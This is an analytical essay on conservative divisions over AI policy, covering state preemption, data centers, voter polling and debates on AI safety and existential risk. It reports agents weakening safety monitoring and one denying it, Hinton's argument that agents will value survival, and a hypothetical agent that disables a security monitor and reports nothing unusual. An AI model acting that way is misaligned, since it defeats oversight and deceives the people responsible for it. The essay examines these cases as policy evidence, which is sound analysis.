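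Swanson and Richards give the standard free-market reply that rising productivity drives wages, so a country that protects old jobs from automation will end up poorer. But they concede that conservatives did not anticipate how badly globalization would hurt particular industries and towns. American Compass grew out of that failure. Its case for caution is strongest if AI displaces people faster than they can find other work, and nobody yet knows whether it will.

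National conservatives distrust large technology firms. Hawley has said that AI works "against the working man" and helps to install "a rich and powerful elite". If such an elite has influence in the White House, state legislatures are an obvious place to resist it. DeSantis, for example, introduced a bill that would let local communities in Florida veto data centers.

However, Democratic states have these powers too. The administration defends preemption partly as a way to stop "woke" laws in blue states, and Colorado's original act was its leading example. A national conservative who wants Florida to be free to restrict chatbots must also accept Colorado's rules on discrimination, or explain why only some states deserve that freedom. The movement also has awkward allies. Public First Action, a safety group to which Anthropic gave $40 million, announced a $15 million campaign for Hawley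 and three other Republicans, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI safety group launches $15 million campaign for Republicans*.

### The institute and City Journal

The Manhattan Institute did not sign the January letter, but this is weak evidence of disagreement because the institute has a rule against taking institutional positions. AEI, Heritage, IFS, American Compass and Cato didn't sign either, and they hardly agree with one another. The institute's promise of "regulatory restraint" is compatible with either supporting preemption or urging each state to leave AI alone.

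Its magazine, *City Journal*, has taken a clearer position on data centers. In April 2026 it ran an essay on why so many Americans have turned against AI just as people in San Francisco believe it is about to transform the world. The essayist blames an "extractivist" view that the industry takes land, power and labor and gives too little back, and argues mainly against Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*, a critical history of OpenAI that compares the leading companies to colonial empires.

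Some of the essay's points are good. Hao had to correct a figure for a Chilean data center's water use that was wrong by a factor of 1,000, and Microsoft has since designed data centers that use no water for cooling. The essayist also argues that stopping a technology harms people, such as patients whose cancers a better system would have caught early. These people are harder to interview than underpaid data labelers, so they tend to be left out of the argument. The essayist concedes more on electricity, accepting that the current grid will strain to meet demand, and proposes building more generating capacity with "sufficient political will".

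The essay is weaker on the right's own objections. It mentions DeSantis's veto bill and a Florida candidate who campaigned against data centers that "jack up our energy bills", but it is mostly about a book written from the left. A populist could accept every correction to Hao and still ask why a family in Florida should pay more for electricity so that a company in California can train a model. Building more power plants answers this only if the companies pay for them. Populists also think a town has a right to refuse a large industrial site, whatever the national benefits, while the essayist treats local vetoes mainly as a threat to progress.

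The essayist criticizes the heads of AI companies for musing about millions of white-collar jobs disappearing, but mostly because such talk damages their cause. The essay does not mention children's safety. Although this is only one writer's view, the essay's priorities match the institute's stated interest in abundant energy and are much closer to the accelerationists' priorities than to those of IFS.

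### What voters think

*The New GOP* (Arm and Knee 2025) analyzes the institute's survey of nearly 3,000 voters, mostly Republicans or Trump supporters, on subjects from tariffs to the moon landing. It reports no question about AI.

In IFS's *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism*, Toscano and Stone (2026) surveyed almost 6,200 Americans, with a national sample and larger local samples in Florida, Kentucky, Louisiana, Tennessee, Utah and Michigan. Nationally, 71% saw AI as concerning or a big threat, and only 8% found it exciting. About 80% wanted Congress to make AI companies liable for harm to children, 76% wanted employers to report layoffs caused by AI, and 62% thought states should be free to regulate AI use.

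The survey also asked people whether they agreed with quotations, without naming the speakers. Forty-four percent agreed with Hawley's attack on AI. Only 32% agreed with Andreessen's claim that developing AI is a moral obligation, and 31% disagreed. Sacks's call to cut red tape did somewhat better, with 35% agreeing and 21% disagreeing, which suggests that voters are less hostile to deregulation than to grand claims about AI.

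To test whether positions on AI affect votes, Toscano and Stone randomly assigned each respondent a hypothetical candidate with a party and one position on AI. Support for liability helped candidates of both parties. Support for preemption hurt Republican candidates in the 17 states where Trump did best, even among Republican-leaning voters, but not in blue or purple states. Random assignment makes the comparison between positions credible, but the experiment can't show how many people would really change their vote over AI. Toscano and Stone advise treating such answers cautiously.

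IFS had publicly opposed broad preemption before it ran the survey, so readers should also be careful with its interpretation of the results. Toscano and Stone conclude that no pro-AI position helps politicians, but also report that Republican voters in blue states favor Republican candidates who support preemption. The finding on children is much more reliable because it is large, it crosses party lines, and an earlier IFS poll with a different sample and polling company produced a similar result.

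The midterms are harder to interpret because Democrats did well almost everywhere. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most Republicans supported by AI-funded committees lost. If voters had been punishing candidates for ties to the AI industry, Republicans who favored regulation should have done noticeably better than those who did not. But the Republicans Public First backed mostly lost too, while its Democrats won. In one Florida district, Democrat Jared Moskowitz, backed by the pro-industry network Leading the Future, beat the Republican backed by Public First. Party seems to explain these results better than AI does, though there are too few races to be sure.

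An NBC exit poll cited by Gage found that 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. The figure probably overstates their importance, since people often call an issue important when a pollster names it. Smith also notes that AI was rarely the headline issue of the campaign.

Local ballot measures avoid the problem of party because voters decided on the data centers directly. The 41 measures were spread over 10 states, with almost 20 in Ohio, and the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents were probably best organized in the places that held votes, so the results may exaggerate hostility nationwide. The results also provide little evidence about support for preemption, because the White House framework would leave zoning to the states, and a Republican can vote against a local data center and still want the federal government to set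 the rules for chatbots.

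## How the right divides over AI safety and existential risk

Conservatives disagree about effects of AI that voters can see for themselves, such as data centers and rising electricity bills, and about dangers that nobody can observe yet, including human extinction. They often misunderstand one another because "AI safety" covers several claims that need quite different evidence.

### Misuse, loss of control and human dignity

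The least disputed claim is that people could misuse AI to build weapons or break into computer systems. A more disputed claim is that developers could lose control of an advanced system even if nobody misuses it. The system might pursue aims that nobody intended and resist attempts to stop it, possibly killing everyone. Whether that could happen depends on how capable AI becomes and how well developers can control it, and experts disagree about both. Many religious conservatives object for another reason. They believe that building a machine to rival or replace human beings, even a perfectly safe one, offends human dignity or God.

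Conservatives who think mainly about national security rely on the misuse claim. Populists and national conservatives use all of these claims, sometimes in the same speech. In their Heritage paper, Swanson and Richards worry most about children, which implies that they rank extinction lower. Accelerationists reject the loss-of-control claim most firmly. In a 2023 essay for his firm, a16z, Andreessen complained of "hysterical fear and paranoia" and cited as an example the idea that AI will kill everyone.

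That idea got much more attention in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, a former employer, of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10%, a personal estimate rather than a calculated one. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, recounts both statements but worries more about people using AI to oppress and kill one another.

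### The skeptics' arguments

City Journal has published a long attack on "AI 2027", a forecast by the nonprofit AI Futures Project in which the United States and China race to build superintelligence. Pethokoukis summarizes its two endings. In one, a superintelligence with the wrong goals uses a bioweapon to kill all humans. In the other, a committee of company and government officials keeps control and life becomes "unimaginably amazing", though the committee might use loyal AIs to hold on to power.

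Brian Chau wrote the article. In a post about it on his newsletter, From the New World, he described explaining S-curves "to the City Journal audience". According to a podcast listing from CSPI, a research group, Chau writes the newsletter and founded Alliance for the Future, the accelerationist group that lobbied for the ten-year moratorium on state laws. The article is therefore better evidence of what accelerationists think than of what the institute's scholars think.

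Chau argues in City Journal that every research field starts with a burst of discoveries and slows down as the easy ones run out, so progress over time looks like an S. He quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who says that tasks differ enormously in how much computing power they need. If the logarithm of that requirement follows a bell curve, then the share of tasks that machines can do with computing power C is

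share = Φ((ln C − μ) / σ)

where μ is the average of the logarithms, σ is their spread, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which climbs from 0 to 1. When computing power grows exponentially, ln C rises in a straight line and the share traces an S. Progress is fastest at the midpoint and slows from there.

Under the same formula, however, progress speeds up before the midpoint. The argument therefore depends on where AI is on the curve, and Chau offers only unspecified "preliminary evidence" that the slowdown has begun. He wrote in From the New World's *Progressive "Groups", AI, and Diminishing Returns* that he had predicted a slowdown for years.

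Recent evidence counts against Chau's view. QbitAI reported that the best score on the top tier of FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026. METR, an independent evaluator, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI helping with the research. "AI 2027" relies on this mechanism, which Chau does not discuss. Progress may still flatten, but a plateau far above human ability would not be reassuring. Fast progress alone does not make the forecast's endings likely, because they also require other things to happen.

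Chau's stronger argument, which the coalition letter of January 2026 also makes, is that compliance costs favor large firms over startups. He cites Will Rinehart, an AEI economist, who found that a single federal reporting rule could take a business up to 1,140 hours. But Rinehart's total for existing rules ranges from $4 billion to $177 billion, which is too wide to support a firm conclusion. A rule that covered only the most powerful models would also spare most startups, because few can afford to train one.

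Writing for AEI, Harper (2026) argues more simply in *The Essential Reason AI Will Not Kill Us* that an AI "loosed on the world" would have no "reason or impulse" to harm people. This is a fair reply to films in which machines come to hate their makers, but serious pessimists rarely expect hatred. Neil Chilson describes their fear in Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, an unfavorable review of a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The pessimists argue that developers grow AI systems through training and cannot fully specify their goals, and that a superintelligence with slightly wrong goals would pursue them relentlessly and remove anyone who interfered, out of indifference.

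In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, argues that agents able to create their own subgoals will come to value survival even without an instinct for it, because they cannot finish a task if someone switches them off. The article itself takes a view closer to Harper's, that such stories reveal more about people than about language models.

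Incidents in 2026 fit the pessimists' account of motive better than Harper's. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed failures to contain AI agents that summer, and LawAI, a legal research institute, organized a discussion of them with a Washington think tank. In October, ABC News reported that, according to OpenAI, agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one had then falsely denied doing so. The harm was limited, and OpenAI thought the monitoring cases might reflect benign over-persistence. The incidents are good evidence that an AI can defeat a safeguard without wanting to hurt anyone, but much weaker evidence that one could defeat humanity.

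Other AEI writers concentrate on the remedies. Pethokoukis (2026) argues in *AI Techno-Panic Finds a Home in the Abundance Movement* that calls for a permanent ban on superintelligence were "inevitable" because people across the political spectrum dislike the risk and disruption that come with economic dynamism. In his newsletter, he blames the same "constellation of interests" for alarm about AI and about climate change, though he considers carbon pollution a real problem. This might explain why some people exaggerate, but people who dislike change by temperament can still be right about a particular danger. The comparison also fits Bannon badly, since he is not known for climate activism. The stronger objection to a permanent ban is that it would give up whatever cures and growth superintelligence might bring, even if researchers later found a way to control it.

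Howell (2026) argues in *Should Governments Regulate an AI Model Development Slowdown?* that AI leaders should "look within for solutions" and not pass the problem to politicians. The paper appeared the same month that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for labs and countries to cooperate to "pace" the most advanced AI. Self-restraint is difficult to rely on because a company that slows down alone loses customers to its rivals.

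### Populists and religious conservatives

Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor, gave one of the starkest warnings from the right at the National Conservatism Conference in September 2025. He posted the speech online as *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week* (geoffreymiller, 2025). Miller put the chance that superintelligence would doom humanity at "well over 50%". Because he had found many people "weirdly unconcerned" about extinction, he spent most of the talk arguing that superintelligence would ruin education, work, marriage and religion even if humanity survived.

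Miller argued that economists are wrong to expect new jobs to replace the old ones, because a machine that can do anything a person can would take the new jobs too. Families, he said, would then live on welfare funded by AI companies. He called superintelligence a "false god" and accused its developers of filling "a god-shaped hole in their souls". These arguments don't support one another as well as the talk implies. A superintelligence that reliably obeyed the companies that built it would defeat his argument about extinction but strengthen his argument about jobs.

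Miller wants a global shutdown of superintelligence research. He answers the objection that China would carry on by arguing that the two countries are racing toward a cliff, so both can stop and neither gains by starting again. Game theorists call this a coordination game, in which each side does best by stopping as long as the other stops too. But this holds only if both governments believe that superintelligence would destroy whoever built it. A government that expected to keep control would see winning as the best outcome and would have a reason to cheat. The plan therefore requires both governments to accept a claim that American conservatives still disagree about.

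Kaj Sotala, a safety researcher, objected in a comment that Miller was demonizing much of the AI safety community while claiming to build a coalition. Miller replied that technical safety work is often "safety-washing" by AI companies, and that moral stigma is the main power the public has over those companies.

In May 2026, more than 60 Trump allies sent the president a letter, organized by Humans First, asking for "mandatory testing, evaluation, vetting, and government approval" of potentially dangerous frontier models before release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). This is a much weaker measure than a shutdown. The signatories compared AI with nuclear materials and aviation, and wrote that "we cannot trust these companies to police themselves", as the Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models* (2026) reports. The dangers they named were bioweapons,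 attacks on critical infrastructure and manipulation of financial markets. These are all forms of misuse, so people could support the letter even if they think loss of control is science fiction.

The signatories were a broader group than the "MAGA" label suggests. Besides Bannon, they included Michael Toscano of IFS, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI and Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned on existential risk for years, according to The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models*. Around three dozen were church leaders, according to WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of 'potentially dangerous' AI systems*. Many religious Christians see AI as a kind of "false god", Fortune (2026) reports, but the letter's case for testing did not depend on theology. Misuse is probably the easiest concern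 for such a mixed group to agree on.

Joe Allen, a former editor on Bannon's podcast, debated Joe Lonsdale, a venture capitalist and co-founder of the software company Palantir, in Dallas on September 9, 2026. Smith (2026), in *AI loses a Dallas debate*, describes a "hard-right crowd" and judges that Allen dominated. Allen called data centers incubators for "algorithmic immigrants" that had "already broken out and invaded other companies". Miller had used the same comparison a year earlier, but Allen could now point to real incidents. Allen also talked about children, AI teachers and synthetic relationships, complained that billionaires had made the decisions without consulting people like him, and said that government was the only solution.

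Lonsdale placed AI in an American tradition of growth through new technology, alongside railroads, the Wright brothers' flights at Kitty Hawk and the Boeing 747. He blamed some of the opposition on Chinese "psyops", partly on the basis of a report on 200 little-seen social media accounts. His historical argument was better, but the 747 is an odd example for an opponent of regulation, because Boeing had to get the aircraft certified before airlines could carry passengers in it. The May letter proposes roughly the same requirement for AI developers. Curtis Yarvin, a writer popular on the new right, told the same event that Silicon Valley's engineers were "high on their own supply".

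### The institute's people

Nick Whitaker, then a fellow at the Manhattan Institute, disagreed with Chau on most of this in his research report for the institute, *A Playbook for AI Policy* (2024). He expected rapid progress to continue and saw no particular reason for it to stop at the human level. He called it "dangerous" to assume that AI will be inconsequential. He also took the control problem seriously. Developers train models partly by having people grade their answers, and Whitaker warned that this method fails once a model's work is too sophisticated for people to judge. He wanted the federal government to fund research into how to oversee such models and how they reach their answers.

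Whitaker treats loss of control as a national security problem and does not base his case on human extinction. He recommends deregulating energy and data centers while overseeing the most powerful models fairly strictly. Companies and a federal institute would test models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations to see whether they could help with weapons of mass destruction, persuade people at a superhuman level, or "survive and spread" without human help. Developers would have to report incidents in which an AI deceived users or acted on its own in unintended ways, a rule that would have covered several of the 2026 cases.

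The threshold has held up less well. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations. Whitaker wanted officials to review the number regularly, but mainly so they could raise it if larger models proved harmless.

Views in City Journal vary more. The summary of *The Techlash is Silly. We Still Have to Address It* (2026) dismisses predictions that "the sky is falling". Another City Journal essayist asks whether people would want to live "like domestic pets" while machines took care of everything. That worry about human dignity is closer to Miller's than to Chau's.

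Rufo and Jonathan Keeperman, who host a show together, believe there is a reasonable center between utopian and apocalyptic views of AI, according to Blaze Media, which produces the show. Their guest on a 2026 episode was Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that had worked with American Compass on *The Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook* (2025). In Blaze's summary, Hammond called new bioweapons and autonomous malware legitimate concerns, and thought it fortunate that an American company had been first to build a model that could find holes in critical infrastructure. He described the country as on a "knife edge" between a Chinese-style surveillance state and anarchy, and wanted a state that was strong but bound by law.

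Keeperman asked whether Washington really had more control over AI companies than Beijing did. The summary includes no quotes from Rufo, so the episode is evidence that he is interested in a middle position, but not that he shares Hammond's version of it.

Rufo's better-known concern is whose values a model serves. When he says models should be aligned with America's national interests, he means they should have the right loyalties. Safety researchers usually use "alignment" to mean that a model reliably does what people intend, whatever their politics. Suppose a federal agency tells an AI agent to repair a network by midnight. The agent has no partisan slant, and its developer trained it to put American interests first. A security monitor slows the work, so the agent switches the monitor off, finishes on time and reports that nothing unusual happened. A safety researcher would call the agent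 misaligned, even though Rufo would have no complaint about its values.

A rule against woke AI would not catch that agent, and a model that faithfully carried out its developer's partisan instructions would pass a test for reliable obedience. Whitaker treats the two problems separately, leaving political bias in consumer products mostly to competition, with more scrutiny for uses such as courts, and reserving mandatory testing for dangerous capabilities. Miller conflates them when he warns both that nobody can align superintelligence with human interests and that its makers would use it to teach children "Bay Area leftist" values. Both worries are reasonable, but if nobody could control a superintelligence, its makers could not rely on it to teach their values.

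### Testing without licensing

The May letter asked for both testing and licensing of AI models. Testing shows officials what a model can do, while licensing, or approval before release, also lets them stop the company from releasing it. If a test found that a model could shut down a power grid, a government without licensing power could warn utilities and pressure the developer, but it might need another law to block the release.

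Google, Microsoft, xAI and other companies had already agreed to give the government early access to their most advanced models for security reviews, according to the Washington Examiner. Even officials who supported testing had backed away from government approval, Axios found. In May, Londono argued for keeping regulation light because each new model will bring more risks, and a government that panics every time has no real policy. This is a good argument against improvised rules, but it also supports a standing test applied the same way to every powerful model.

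Republican voters seem willing to go further than the White House. Fortune reports that in a poll released that month, 79% of them wanted the government to test models for safety before release, and 87% wanted it to have the power to block models that threaten national security. The Future of Life Institute, whose Van Beek had just signed the letter, sponsored the poll. Support was probably higher for the stronger power partly because the question used the words "national security threat", and few Republicans would tell a pollster that the government should allow one.

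Technology billionaires persuaded Trump to back off an executive order on AI in May, according to Fortune. In June he issued one on testing models for security threats, which Sacks said created no licensing system. Trump thus accepted the misuse claim without requiring the government approval that Bannon had demanded.

Trump's tone moved toward the worried camp over the autumn. In September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. According to Reuters, he told reporters in early November "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. Later that month, Bloomberg reported, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". Mandatory approval of new models still looks unlikely while he is president.
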